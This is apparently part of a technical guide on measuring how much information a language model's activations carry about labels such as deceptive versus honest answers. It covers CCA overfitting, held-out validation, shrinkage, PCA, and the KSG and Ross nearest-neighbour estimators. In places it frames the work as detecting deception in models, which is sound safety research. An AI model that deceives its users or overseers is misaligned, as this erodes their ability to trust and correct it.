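With 4,000 examples in the fitting set, the estimated covariance matrix has rank at most 3,999, so it has no inverse and the whitening step fails. If the software instead uses a pseudo-inverse, which skips the directions without variance, CCA will find a direction along which all the "deceptive" examples fall on one point and all the "honest" ones on another. The in-sample $\rho^2$ is then 1, even if the labels were assigned by coin flip.

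A few thousand more examples would not be enough to prevent perfect separation by chance. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) explains Cover's theorem, which implies that a flat boundary can usually separate randomly labelled points until there are about twice as many points as dimensions. *On the probability of linear separability through intrinsic volumes* (Kuchelmeister, 2024) quotes the exact formula. For 4,096 coordinates and coin-flip labels, it gives a chance of perfect separation of about 98% with 8,000 examples and about 1% with 8,400.

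Past that threshold the classes overlap, but the correlation is still too high. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) gives the exact distribution of the in-sample $R^2$ when a regression fits only noise. For a yes-or-no label, $R^2$ equals CCA's $\rho^2$. Its average is $d/(n-1)$ for $d$ coordinates and $n$ examples, so 400 coordinates and 2,000 examples give 0.20. The standard deviation is only 0.013, and a result that consistent can easily be mistaken for a real effect.

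The next table converts these correlations to information for a balanced label, assuming Gaussian activations. The true value is zero in every row.

| Coordinates per example | In-sample $\rho^2$ from pure noise | Apparent information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 0.05 | 0.04 |
| 1 to 5 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| 1 to 2 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 1 to 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

*Applied Causal Inference Powered by ML and AI* (2024) uses three of these ratios, 1 to 20, 1 to 2 and 1 to 1, as its standard example of overfitting. When there are half as many coordinates as examples, pure noise looks the same as the running example, where the activations actually hold 0.486 bit.

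Overfitting also makes the direction worse, which lowers the result on new data. With the running example in 400 coordinates and CCA fitted on 2,000 examples, the usual large-sample approximation puts the in-sample $\rho^2$ at about 0.6 instead of 0.5, and measuring on the same examples would give about 0.62 bit. On held-out examples, the class means lie 0.82 standard deviations from the midpoint instead of 1, and the projection holds about 0.36 bit. The true value, 0.486 bit, is roughly halfway between the two. Helmer, Warrington and colleagues (2024), in *On the stability of canonical correlation analysis and partial least squares*, found the same pattern in simulations with several variables on each side, where in-sample correlations were too high and cross-validated ones were too low by a similar amount.

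More data does not help if the number of coordinates grows at the same rate. Bykhovskaya and Gorin (2023), in *High-Dimensional Canonical Correlation Analysis*, proved that the estimated directions do not converge to the true ones when the number of variables in each set grows in proportion to the sample size, and derived the size of the error. Their setting has many variables on both sides, but the 400-coordinate example has the same problem even though its yes-or-no label is a single variable.

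This has happened in brain imaging research. Dinga, Schmaal and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the evidence for biotypes of depression*, repeated the procedure of a well-known study that used CCA to link brain connectivity to symptoms. They had 187 participants, 17 symptom scores and 150 connectivity features. The first two canonical correlations were 0.99 and 0.98 in sample and about zero on test data. Helmer and colleagues then collected 100 such analyses from 31 publications and found that the number of examples per feature alone explained 83% of the variation in the reported correlations.

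### Remedies and their costs

The basic remedy is to measure on held-out data. *A framework for interpretation and testing of sparse canonical correlations* (2023) recommends testing the out-of-sample correlation, because the in-sample one picks up spurious associations. Every choice that uses labels has to be made on the fitting set alone. Dinga and colleagues, for example, chose the 150 features out of 37,675 that correlated best with the symptoms, so the selection had already fitted some noise before CCA began. In work on language models, picking the layer or token position with the strongest result is the same kind of selection and should also use only the fitting set.

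Splitting the data leaves fewer examples both for fitting the direction and for estimating the mutual information. With 2,400 labelled examples of the 400-coordinate problem, fitting on 2,000 gives a direction that holds about 0.36 bit, but the remaining 400 examples leave a standard error of about 0.04 bit even for someone who knows the densities. An even split lowers the standard error to about 0.02 bit, but the direction then holds only about 0.29 bit. An analyst can also swap the two halves and average the two estimates, which uses every example for both purposes.

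Shrinkage can give a better direction from the same fitting set. It replaces $\Sigma_T$ with $\Sigma_T + \lambda I$, where $\lambda$ is a positive number and $I$ the identity matrix. The sum always has an inverse. As $\lambda$ grows, the direction moves towards the plain difference between the class means. This helps in the 400-coordinate example if all the noise is uncorrelated and has the same variance, because the mean difference then holds about 0.43 bit on new data instead of 0.36. In the example with correlated noise, the same change would lower the information from 0.824 bit towards 0.486. The best $\lambda$ depends on the activations, so the analyst has to choose it by cross-validation within the fitting set. *ExplainIt!* (2019) tested a cross-validated penalty on pure noise with 500 predictors and 1,000 examples, and found that it brought $R^2$ back towards zero from the value of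 about 0.5 that ordinary regression gives.

The analyst can also reduce the activations with principal component analysis (PCA) before running CCA. PCA finds the uncorrelated directions along which the activations vary most. It doesn't use labels, so the analyst can fit it on as many unlabelled activations as the model can produce. CCA then runs on perhaps 50 coordinates instead of 4,096. However, PCA may remove the label's direction. In the running example, $t$ has a variance of 2, half from the class means and half from the spread. If 50 independent noise coordinates each have a variance above 2, the first 50 components will consist of noise, and PCA will discard the information about the label.

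Helmer and colleagues describe this as a trade-off. Using fewer dimensions reduces the number of examples required, but it also weakens the correlation, which increases the number required. In data from 20,000 participants in the UK Biobank, a large health database, the correlation rose with the number of brain-imaging components up to about 20 to 40 and then levelled off. Their simulations suggest that a stable result requires about 50 examples per feature when the true correlation is 0.3. At that rate, 4,096 raw coordinates would require more than 200,000 labelled examples, while 50 components would require about 2,500.

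### Other ways to choose the projection

PCA can also replace CCA, with the top components as $Z$. Tsur and colleagues show that, for Gaussian data, the top $k$ components are the $k$-dimensional orthogonal projection with the highest entropy. PCA therefore summarises the activations well, but most of their variation may be unrelated to the label. In the example with correlated noise, the first principal component puts positive weight on both $t$ and $m$, although removing the noise requires weights of opposite signs. This component keeps 0.27 of the available 0.824 bits, less than $t$ alone.

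The opposite approach is to choose the projection by mutual information directly. Tsur and colleagues define the max-sliced mutual information as the largest mutual information between any $k$-dimensional linear projections of the two variables. With a yes-or-no label only the activations need projecting, and the quantity becomes

$$\max_W \, I(WT;Y),$$

where $W$ has $k$ rows. By the data processing inequality this is still a lower bound on $I(T;Y)$, and it is the highest that $k$ linear combinations can give. When both variables are jointly Gaussian, the solution is the CCA projection. The same is true for a yes-or-no label if both classes are Gaussian with equal covariance, since the CCA direction already keeps everything. The two methods differ when the classes differ in more than their means, for example in their spread.

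Tsur and colleagues compared the methods on images of handwritten digits, cut into top and bottom halves. Each method chose projections that related the two halves, and a classifier then tried to identify the digit from those projections. According to their supplementary materials, ten linear max-sliced projections gave 70.2% accuracy, and ten CCA projections gave 59.5%. With one projection the figures were 27.4% and 26.1%, a difference within the variation between runs. Neither method used labels to choose its projections, so the comparison is only indirect evidence about safety labels, but it gives little reason to expect a large gain from max-slicing over CCA when $k = 1$.

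Max-sliced mutual information is also harder to optimize than CCA. CCA has a closed-form solution, while max-sliced mutual information requires training a neural network together with the projection, and the training can stop at a poor local optimum. The method can also overfit, because it picks whichever direction looks most informative in the sample. An error bound proved by Tsur and colleagues doesn't rule this out, even though it shrinks with the square root of the sample size and has no explicit term for the number of activation coordinates. The bound limits the expected error for each projection separately, whereas a search depends on the expected value of the largest error across all projections, which can be much bigger. If the activations are pure noise, the estimate for any single direction chosen in advance is near zero, but with 4,096 coordinates and 4,000 examples, a search would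 still find a direction that appears to determine the label completely. This projection therefore needs held-out data as much as CCA does.

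## How the Kraskov nearest-neighbour estimator works

CCA turns each held-out activation vector into one or a few numbers. The next step is to measure how much information those numbers carry about the label. The Kraskov–Stögbauer–Grassberger estimator, KSG for short, does this for two continuous variables, $X$ and $Y$. Here $X$ is the projection $Z$, and $Y$ could be the average harm rating that a panel of annotators gives each answer. (A yes-or-no label needs a modified version.)

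A continuous variable with density $f$ has the entropy $H(X) = -\int f(x)\log f(x)\,dx$, the average of $-\log f$. Unlike the entropy of a label, it can be negative, and it changes with the units of $X$. These changes cancel in the mutual information,

$$I(X;Y) = H(X) + H(Y) - H(X,Y).$$

All three entropies are averages of a log density, so estimating the log density at each sample point is enough to estimate the mutual information.

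### Density from neighbour distances

Sample points lie close together where the density is high. In 1987 Kozachenko and Leonenko turned this into an entropy estimator. Let $r_i$ be the distance from point $x_i$ to its $k$-th nearest neighbour, where $k$ is a small whole number that the analyst chooses. Measure distance with the maximum norm, which is the largest difference in any single coordinate. All points closer than $r_i$ then lie in a cube with side $2r_i$ and volume $(2r_i)^d$, where $d$ is now the number of coordinates of $X$. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a new sample falls in this cube. If the density hardly varies inside it,

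$$p_i \approx f(x_i)\,(2r_i)^d.$$

The analyst can measure $r_i$ but doesn't know $p_i$. However, the distribution of $p_i$ over repeated samples is known exactly. For the cube to have a probability between $p$ and $p + dp$, $k-1$ of the other $N-1$ points must fall inside it, one must fall in a thin shell at its surface, and $N-k-1$ must fall outside. This has the probability

$$\frac{(N-1)!}{(k-1)!\,(N-k-1)!}\;p^{k-1}(1-p)^{N-k-1}\,dp.$$

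The density $f$ does not appear, so the distribution is the same whatever the shape of the data and however many coordinates they have.

The average of $\log p_i$ follows from a standard integral,

$$\int_0^1 p^{a-1}(1-p)^{b-1}\,dp = \frac{\Gamma(a)\,\Gamma(b)}{\Gamma(a+b)},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers, with $\Gamma(n) = (n-1)!$. Take the logarithm of both sides and differentiate with respect to $a$. The left side becomes the average of $\log p$, and the right side becomes $\psi(a) - \psi(a+b)$, where $\psi$, the digamma function, is the derivative of $\log\Gamma$. Setting $a = k$ and $b = N-k$ gives

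$$\mathbb{E}[\log p_i] = \psi(k) - \psi(N).$$

For positive integers, the digamma function is given by $\psi(n+1) = h_n - \gamma$, where $h_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n$, $h_0 = 0$, and $\gamma \approx 0.5772$ is Euler's constant. For large $n$, $\psi(n)$ is close to $\ln n - 1/(2n)$.

The cube contains a share $k/N$ of the probability on average, but the average logarithm of that share is lower than $\log(k/N)$, because the average of a logarithm is lower than the logarithm of the average. With a large sample, $\log(k/N)$ is too high by 0.58 nat for $k=1$ and by 0.18 nat for $k=3$. *Demystifying Fixed k-Nearest Neighbor Information Estimators* (Gao, Oh and Viswanath, 2016) notes that correcting for this difference is crucial for a small fixed $k$ and becomes unnecessary if $k$ grows with the sample.

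Replacing $\log p_i$ with its average gives an estimate of the log density:

$$\log f(x_i) \approx \psi(k) - \psi(N) - d\log(2r_i).$$

For example, take 1,000 points on a line and a point whose third neighbour is 0.002 away. The estimate is $0.923 - 6.907 + 5.521 = -0.463$, where the simpler guess would give $-0.288$. Averaging over all points and changing the sign gives the Kozachenko–Leonenko estimator,

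$$\hat H(X) = \psi(N) - \psi(k) + \frac{d}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \log(2r_i).$$

The estimator's only approximation is to treat the density as constant inside each cube. This assumption is least accurate near sharp edges and in sparse tails, where the cubes are large. Zhao and Lai (2018), in *Analysis of KNN Information Estimators for Smooth Distributions*, proved that for at least one smooth density the estimator does not approach the true entropy, even with unlimited data, unless the analyst caps the distances. Devroye and Gyorfi (2022), in *On the Consistency of the Kozachenko Leonenko Entropy Estimate*, studied when the estimator converges without assuming that the density is smooth. They say it is an open problem whether any entropy estimator converges for every density with finite entropy.

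### One radius for all three entropies

If we estimate mutual information by applying this formula three times with the same $k$, the three estimates work at different scales. With 1,000 points spread evenly over a unit square and $k=1$, the square around a typical point has to cover about a thousandth of the area to reach a neighbour, so its side is about 0.03. Along $x$ alone, an interval 0.001 wide is enough. The joint estimate therefore assumes constant density over a range about 30 times wider than the other two do. Its error differs in size from theirs, so subtracting it does not cancel them.

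KSG uses the same radius for all three. The Kozachenko–Leonenko formula holds for any $k$, and $k$ can differ from point to point. So the analyst finds $r_i$ in the joint space, using the maximum norm over $x$ and $y$ together, and then counts the neighbours within that distance in each variable alone. Let $n_x(i)$ be the number of other points whose $x$ differs from $x_i$ by less than $r_i$. If the next point in $x$ lies exactly at distance $r_i$, it is the $(n_x(i)+1)$-th neighbour, and the formula applies with $n_x(i)+1$ in place of $k$:

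$$\hat H(X) = \psi(N) - \langle\psi(n_x+1)\rangle + \frac{d_X}{N}\sum_i \log(2r_i).$$

The angle brackets stand for the average over all points, and $d_X$ and $d_Y$ are the numbers of coordinates of $X$ and $Y$. The estimate for $Y$ has the same form, and the joint estimate is

$$\hat H(X,Y) = \psi(N) - \psi(k) + \frac{d_X+d_Y}{N}\sum_i \log(2r_i).$$

Adding the first two and subtracting the third removes every distance from the formula, which leaves

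$$\hat I(X;Y) = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \langle \psi(n_x+1) + \psi(n_y+1)\rangle.$$

Replacing each digamma function with a logarithm shows what the formula measures. The term for one point becomes roughly

$$\log\frac{k/N}{(n_x/N)\,(n_y/N)},$$

the share of points close to it in both variables, divided by the share that independence would predict. Mutual information is the average logarithm of exactly this kind of ratio.

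Gao and colleagues measured how well the errors cancel by calculating the correlation between the error in the joint entropy and the error in the entropy of $X$, using independent variables and 1,024 points. A higher correlation means the subtraction removes more of the error.

| Data | Three separate estimates | KSG |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on a square | 0.13 | 0.93 |
| Two Gaussians | 0.46 | 0.68 |

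Gao and colleagues suggest that this higher correlation is the main reason KSG is more accurate. The cancellation is still incomplete, especially for the Gaussians.

Removing the distances also limits how much a single point's term can change the estimate. The Kozachenko–Leonenko formula contains $\log r_i$, which grows without limit as a point moves away from all the others, whereas KSG contains only counts, which cannot exceed the sample size. Zhao and Lai calculate that an unusual count at one point can change the estimate by at most $\ln(N+1)/N$, or about 0.007 nat with 1,000 points, so they could analyse KSG without capping the distances.

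### The first algorithm

*Estimating Mutual Information* gives two versions of the estimator. The first uses the formula just derived:

1. **Find the radius:** for each point $i$, calculate its distance to every other point as the larger of the distance in $x$ and the distance in $y$. The $k$-th smallest of these distances is $r_i$.
2. **Count in $x$:** let $n_x(i)$ be the number of other points whose distance in $x$ is strictly less than $r_i$.
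3. **Count in $y$:** find $n_y(i)$ in the same way.
4. **Average:** calculate $\psi(n_x(i)+1) + \psi(n_y(i)+1)$ for each point, take the mean, and subtract it from $\psi(k) + \psi(N)$.

The estimate is in nats. If $X$ or $Y$ has several coordinates, any norm can be used within each variable, but the joint distance must be the maximum of the distances in $X$ and $Y$. The joint neighbourhood is then the product of a neighbourhood in $X$ and one in $Y$, so the volume terms cancel.

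The two variables should have similar scales, because otherwise one of them determines almost every radius. Kraskov and colleagues suggest rescaling both to unit variance. They also warn that the counts are unreliable when many points have identical coordinates, as in coarsely rounded data. To break the ties, they recommend adding random noise of around $10^{-10}$.

### Six points by hand

Suppose six answers have the following projected activations $x$ and average harm ratings $y$, and let $k = 1$. All the values are invented.

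| Point | $x$ | $y$ | $r$ | $n_x$ | $n_y$ | $h_{n_x} + h_{n_y}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 1.7 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3.1 | 2.6 | 1.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| D | 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 5.7 | 4.5 | 1.1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 7.5 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Point A is 0.7 away from point B in $x$ and 1.0 in $y$, so its distance from B is 1.0. Point C is 1.4 away in $x$ and 0.5 in $y$, so its distance is 1.4. The other points are further away, so A is B's nearest neighbour and $r = 1.0$. Only A is less than 1.0 from B in $x$, so $n_x = 1$. In $y$, only C is less than 1.0 from B, so $n_y = 1$. A does not count in $y$ because it is exactly 1.0 away.

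Because every argument of $\psi$ is a whole number, Euler's constant appears twice with each sign and cancels. The formula becomes

$$\hat I = h_{k-1} + h_{N-1} - \langle h_{n_x} + h_{n_y}\rangle.$$

Here $h_0 = 0$ and $h_5 = 2.283$, and the mean of the last column is $8/6 = 1.333$. The estimate is 0.95 nat, or 1.37 bits.

If we keep the $x$ values but reorder the ratings of A to F to 4.9, 1.1, 6.8, 2.6, 4.5 and 2.1, the neighbours in the joint space are further away, the counts rise, and their harmonic sums average 2.667. The estimate falls to $-0.38$ nat. True mutual information cannot be negative, but an estimator that averages zero on independent data has to fall below zero in some samples to balance those where it is above. Replacing negative estimates with zero before averaging them biases the result upward, which is the wrong direction for a lower bound.

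### The second algorithm

The first algorithm makes a small counting error. The $k$-th neighbour lies on the edge of the square around a point, and either its $x$ distance or its $y$ distance determines $r_i$. For B, the $y$ distance to A set the radius. B's interval in $y$ therefore ends exactly at a data point, as the derivation requires, but its interval in $x$ ends between two points. *Conditional Mutual Information Estimation for Mixed Discrete and Continuous Variables with Nearest Neighbors* (2019) explains that adding 1 to the count is correct for only one of the two variables. According to Gao and colleagues, the resulting error in the other variable's entropy is on the order of 1 divided by the count.

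The second algorithm replaces the square with a rectangle. *Least Dependent Component Analysis Based on Mutual Information* describes it as the smallest rectangle around the point that contains $k$ neighbours. Its half-widths in $x$ and $y$ are usually different, and the analyst counts the points within each of them, this time including any that lie exactly on the edge. With these new counts,

$$\hat I^{(2)}(X;Y) = \psi(k) - \frac1k + \psi(N) - \langle\psi(n_x) + \psi(n_y)\rangle.$$

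The extra $-1/k$ arises because the expected log probability of the rectangle is $\psi(k) - 1/k - \psi(N)$. The second algorithm also gives 0.95 nat on the six points.

This version also takes a shortcut. If the rectangle is narrower than the square, the parts of the square outside it must be empty, but the estimates of $H(X)$ and $H(Y)$ ignore this. Kraskov and colleagues acknowledge the omission and say they ultimately rely on numerical tests to justify their estimates. For the same $k$, they found that the first algorithm has slightly smaller random errors and the second has smaller systematic errors. The difference is only serious in very high dimensions, so either algorithm is adequate for a projection to a few numbers.

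### The 2004 tests

The main tests in *Estimating Mutual Information* used pairs of Gaussian variables, for which the correlation $\rho$ gives the exact mutual information. Kraskov and colleagues used correlations of 0, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. They simulated more than two million datasets for each sample size up to 1,000 points, and about 100,000 datasets for the largest size, 40,000 points. The average error shrank towards zero as the samples grew. Except in very large samples, the error for correlated variables was about a tenth of that of the best earlier method, which divides the plane into adaptive bins.

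They also tested a vector against a single number, which is closest to the case of a projected activation and a label. With 50,000 points and correlations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, the average estimates agreed well with the true values in every dimension they tried. An earlier method gave clearly wrong estimates in six or more dimensions.

These data were mostly Gaussian, and the choice of coordinates can matter a great deal for other distributions. In one test distribution, most points lay close to the two axes. The algorithm failed on the raw values but gave excellent results after Kraskov and colleagues took the logarithm of both variables, which does not change the true mutual information. They recommend transforming very skewed variables until each has a single, roughly symmetric peak. For projected activations, a histogram of $Z$ on the fitting set would show whether this is necessary.

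One of Kraskov and colleagues' checks on real data is weaker than it looks, because it relies on a covariance bound from their paper's appendix that Foster and Grassberger later retracted for general distributions. For a pair of yeast genes measured in 300 samples, they used the bound to calculate a minimum of 1.1 nats from the correlation. Estimates with $k$ below 5 were consistent with this minimum, but an estimate of about 0.7 nat with $k = 50$ was not.

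### Exactness under independence

The most surprising result was that the average error for uncorrelated Gaussians was indistinguishable from zero at every sample size, even though each of the three entropy estimates has its own error. The same was true, to within random errors of about 0.001 to 0.0001 nat, for independent uniform and exponential variables and for independent pairs in which only one variable was Gaussian. Kraskov and colleagues conjectured that both estimates average exactly zero if and only if the variables are independent, but said they had no proof.

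The "if" half follows from a counting argument. A square grows around one fixed point until $k$ of the other $N-1$ points are within range in both $x$ and $y$. As it grows, points come within range one at a time in $x$ and one at a time in $y$. If the variables are independent, a point's place in the $x$ order gives no information about its place in the $y$ order, so every pairing of the two orders is equally likely.

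Suppose $a$ points are within range in $x$ and $b$ in $y$, and the next two arrivals are one in each variable. Swapping these two arrivals can change the final counts only if the square stops at one of them. That requires $k-1$ or $k-2$ points to be within range in both already. Let $P_c$ be the probability that this number is $c$. Averaged over the pairings, the swap changes $h_{n_x} + h_{n_y}$ by an amount proportional to

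$$P_{k-2}\,(a-k+2)(b-k+2) - P_{k-1}\,(k-1)(N-a-b+k-2).$$

With random pairing, $P_c$ follows the hypergeometric distribution for drawing without replacement, and the two terms are equal. The order of arrivals therefore doesn't affect the average, so we can use the simplest order, in which all $N-1$ points come within range in $x$ first. The square then stops growing at the $k$-th arrival in $y$, with $n_x = N-1$ and $n_y = k-1$. The average of $h_{n_x} + h_{n_y}$ is $h_{N-1} + h_{k-1}$, which equals the constant in the formula, so the average estimate is zero. In the second algorithm, the narrower side of the rectangle lowers the average by $1/k$, and the extra term in its formula offsets this.

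The argument uses only the order of the distances, so it holds for every sample size, $k$, dimension and distribution without ties. It also applies to a permutation control, in which the analyst shuffles the labels and repeats the estimate. Over all possible shuffles of a dataset without ties, the estimates average exactly zero. An average clearly above zero over many shuffles probably comes from ties or a programming error.

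The "only if" half fails for very small samples. With two points and $k=1$, both algorithms always return zero, however strongly the variables depend on each other.

The estimator can be biased when the variables are dependent, even if it is unbiased when they are independent. In the Gaussian tests with $\rho = 0.9$, it had systematic errors at every finite sample size. For weak dependence, Kraskov and colleagues proposed that the ratio of the estimate to the true value usually approaches a constant close to 1. If so, the error shrinks in proportion to the information. They found one family of distributions where the ratio did not behave this way, and the estimates for that family were too low.

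### Consistency

In 2016, twelve years after KSG was published, Gao and colleagues gave the first proof that it is consistent for dependent variables, meaning that the probability of an error larger than any fixed amount falls to zero as the sample grows. Their version also counts points exactly at distance $r_i$ and uses $\log N$ instead of $\psi(N)$, but these differences vanish in large samples.

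The proof requires the joint density $f$ to be smooth almost everywhere, with bounded second derivatives, and the average of $|\log f|$ to be finite. Gaussians meet these conditions. The conditional densities of $X$ given $Y$ and of $Y$ given $X$ must also be bounded, which rules out a continuous label that the projection determines exactly. In that case the true mutual information is infinite.

The theorem also requires $k$ to be larger than both $d_X/d_Y$ and $d_Y/d_X$. This means $k \ge 2$ when $X$ and $Y are each a single number, and $k \ge 4$ for a three-number projection with a single-number label. Many of the 2004 tests used $k=1$, which the theorem does not cover, but their errors shrank as well.

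A consistent estimator can still have a large error at a particular sample size, and the error can be in either direction. Zhao and Lai later proved bounds on how fast the bias of the first algorithm shrinks. Their bounds cover Gaussians, which an earlier bound by Gao and colleagues did not. All these results assume that both variables have densities. A yes-or-no label has no density, so neither the derivation nor the proofs apply to it directly.

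## Adapting the estimator to a yes-or-no label

When the label $Y$ is 0 or 1, all the points $(z, y)$ lie on two parallel lines in the plane. Lines have no area, so the joint density that the KSG derivation assumes does not exist. The derivation treats the probability in a small square as density times area, so halving the square's side should quarter the probability, but here the probability only halves.

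The distances between labels also cause a problem, because examples in the same class have the same label value and each example's nearest neighbours in $Y$ are therefore at distance zero. The Kozachenko–Leonenko formula takes the logarithm of that distance, so it estimates the label's entropy as minus infinity. Einig and colleagues note that this is the theoretical value for a distribution with point masses. But it makes the sum of three separate entropy estimates useless, because the mutual information also comes out as minus infinity, as Gao, Kannan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Estimating Mutual Information for Discrete-Continuous Mixtures*.

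The logarithms of distances cancel in the KSG formula, so a program given the labels as the numbers 0 and 1 will run without an error and return a finite number that can be badly wrong.

### Labels entered as numbers

KSG measures the distance between two points by the larger of their differences in $z$ and $y$. With numeric labels, the difference in $y$ is 0 within a class and 1 between classes. The formula's value for a point therefore depends on whether $r$, the distance to its $k$-th neighbour, is below or above 1.

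If $r < 1$, all $k$ neighbours share the point's label, because every example with the other label is at least 1 away. The strict count in $y$ then includes every other member of the point's class, so $n_y + 1 = N_y$, the size of the class. The label therefore affects both the choice of neighbours and the count, as it should.

If $r > 1$, every example is within range in $y$, so $n_y + 1 = N$. The neighbours are simply the nearest points in $z$, whatever their labels, and $k-1$ of them are strictly closer than $r$, so $n_x + 1 = k$. The point's term is

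$$\psi(k) + \psi(N) - \psi(k) - \psi(N) = 0.$$

When the $k$-th nearest activation is typically more than 1 away, nearly every term is zero and so is the estimate, even if the activations determine the label completely. In the running example with 1,000 answers, the third-nearest neighbour along $t$ is usually less than 0.01 away, so numeric labels cause no trouble. Multiplying the activations by 1,000 leaves the true information at 0.486 bit but makes about 99% of the terms zero. Zero is a valid lower bound, but an analyst could easily read it as evidence that the model does not represent deception.

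### The Ross estimator

A label does not need an axis at all. Ross (2014), in *Mutual Information between Discrete and Continuous Data Sets*, starts from a different expression for mutual information,

$$I(Z;Y) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid Y),$$

which involves only the density of $Z$ in the whole sample and its density within each class. Both exist for a yes-or-no label, and the Kozachenko–Leonenko method can estimate both.

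For each example:

1. Find the $k$-th nearest neighbour in $Z$ among the examples with the same label, and call its distance $r$.
2. Count all examples within distance $r$, whatever their label. Include the $k$-th neighbour but not the example itself. This count is $m$.

The neighbour at distance $r$ is the $k$-th nearest in the class and the $m$-th nearest in the whole sample. With $d$ coordinates in $Z$, the two estimates of log density are

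$$\log p(z \mid y) \approx \psi(k) - \psi(N_y) - d\log(2r), \qquad \log p(z) \approx \psi(m) - \psi(N) - d\log(2r).$$

Subtracting the second from the first removes the distances. Averaging over all examples gives the Ross estimator,

$$\hat I(Z;Y) = \psi(N) - \langle\psi(N_y)\rangle + \psi(k) - \langle\psi(m)\rangle.$$

If the two classes are well mixed around a point, many examples of the other class are closer to it than its $k$-th neighbour from its own class, so $m$ is large and the point's term is low. If the classes are far apart, $m = k$.

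With numeric labels, the first KSG algorithm gives exactly the same terms as the Ross estimator when $r < 1$, because then $n_x + 1 = m$. The second KSG algorithm gives a result about 0.33 nat below the Ross estimate with $k=3$, because its formula subtracts $1/k$ for variation along the label axis even though its rectangle has zero width there.

The Ross estimator also averages exactly zero when the labels are unrelated to $Z$, and the proof is shorter than for KSG. For a given point, the probability that a new sample would fall closer than each of the other $N-1$ points is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The logarithm of the $m$-th smallest of these probabilities averages $\psi(m) - \psi(N)$. The $m$-th nearest neighbour overall is also the $k$-th nearest of the $N_y - 1$ other points in the class, so the same logarithm averages $\psi(k) - \psi(N_y)$. The two averages must be equal,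 so $\langle\psi(m)\rangle = \psi(k) + \psi(N) - \psi(N_y)$, and the point's term averages zero. A permutation control on data without ties should therefore centre on zero here too.

### A worked case

Suppose three honest answers (class A) have projected activations 0, 1 and 3, and three deceptive ones (class B) have 4, 6 and 9. Let $k=1$.

| Class | $z$ | Nearest in own class | $r$ | Examples within $r$ | $m$ |
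|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1, 4 | 2 |
| B | 4 | 6 | 2 | 3, 6 | 2 |
| B | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| B | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 1 |

Only the two answers at the border, 3 and 4, have a neighbour from the other class that is closer than their own. Euler's constant cancels again, which leaves only harmonic sums:

$$\hat I = h_5 - h_2 + h_0 - \langle h_{m-1}\rangle = 2.283 - 1.5 + 0 - \tfrac{2}{6} = 0.45 \text{ nat}.$$

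The first KSG algorithm with labels 0 and 1 gives three different answers for the same data, depending on the units of $z$:

| Units of $z$ | KSG with numeric labels (nats) | Ross (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Divided by 10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| As given | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Multiplied by 10 | 0 | 0.45 |

In the middle row, several distances are exactly 1. The nearest neighbour of the answer at 3 is the answer at 4, even though their labels differ, and the strict counts then exclude that neighbour entirely.

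### The ceiling at the label entropy

The count $m$ can never be smaller than $k$, because it includes the $k$ neighbours from the point's own class. The largest value that the Ross estimator can return is therefore

$$\hat I_{\max} = \psi(N) - \langle\psi(N_y)\rangle,$$

which it reaches when no example has a neighbour from the other class closer than its $k$-th neighbour from its own. For the six answers this is $2.283 - 1.5 = 0.783$ nat. The label entropy is only $\ln 2 = 0.693$ nat, so in a sample this small the estimate can exceed the true maximum.

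The excess disappears in larger samples. Let $p_y = N_y/N$ be the proportion of examples in each class and $C$ the number of classes. Using $\psi(n) \approx \ln n - 1/(2n)$,

$$\hat I_{\max} \approx \ln N - \sum_y p_y \ln(N p_y) - \frac{1}{2N} + \sum_y \frac{p_y}{2Np_y} = H(Y) + \frac{C-1}{2N}.$$

For a yes-or-no label, the ceiling is about $1/(2N)$ nat above the entropy of the labels in the sample:

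| Examples, half in each class | Largest possible estimate (nats) | Excess over $H(Y)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.783 | 0.090 |
| 20 | 0.719 | 0.026 |
| 100 | 0.698 | 0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.694 | 0.0005 |

KSG for two continuous variables also has a ceiling, but it rises with the sample size. The ceiling for labels rules out only impossible values, so it would still allow an estimate of 0.6 nat when the true value is 0.3.

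### Ross's tests

Ross compared the estimator with binning, which sorts the continuous values into groups and computes the information from the proportions of each label in each group. The label had three possible values, and for each value the continuous variable was a single number with either a square-wave or a Gaussian distribution. The true information was known in both cases. Ross drew 100 datasets of 400 points and 100 of 10,000 points from each distribution.

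The nearest-neighbour estimates were consistently good for small $k$, and Ross recommends $k=3$. Binning was accurate only for particular bin sizes. In the datasets of 10,000 points, the best size was about 100 points per bin for the square waves and about 600 for the Gaussians, although the label frequencies were the same. No single bin size beat the nearest-neighbour method on both distributions.

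Small bins make the binning estimate too high, which is a problem for a lower bound. With one point per bin, each bin contains a single label, so the method returns the full label entropy for any data, including noise. In Ross's large datasets that would be about 0.92 nat. With all the points in one bin, the method returns zero.

These tests favour the estimator in some ways. The distributions were simple and had one continuous coordinate, and the rarest label value made up about 12% of the points. A behaviour that occurs in 0.8% of cases would give only about eight positive examples in a sample of 1,000.

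### Small classes and software

Step 1 needs each point to have at least $k$ others in its class, and programs handle smaller classes differently. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) used the Ross estimator to find benchmark questions that are informative about a language model's overall score. The discrete variable was whether a model answered the question correctly. The paper's version of the estimator returns zero if either class has $k$ or fewer members. That would be a poor rule for rare behaviour, because with $k=5$ and five deceptive answers it would return zero even if the activations separated those answers perfectly from the rest.

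Bowyer and colleagues tried values of $k$ from 3 to 9 and found that 5 worked best for right-or-wrong scores and 8 for continuous ones. They had expected a smaller $k$ to suit right-or-wrong scores, since the neighbours all have to come from one class. But they judged $k$ by how well the selected questions predicted scores, not by the accuracy of the information estimates, and they used different benchmarks for the two kinds of score.

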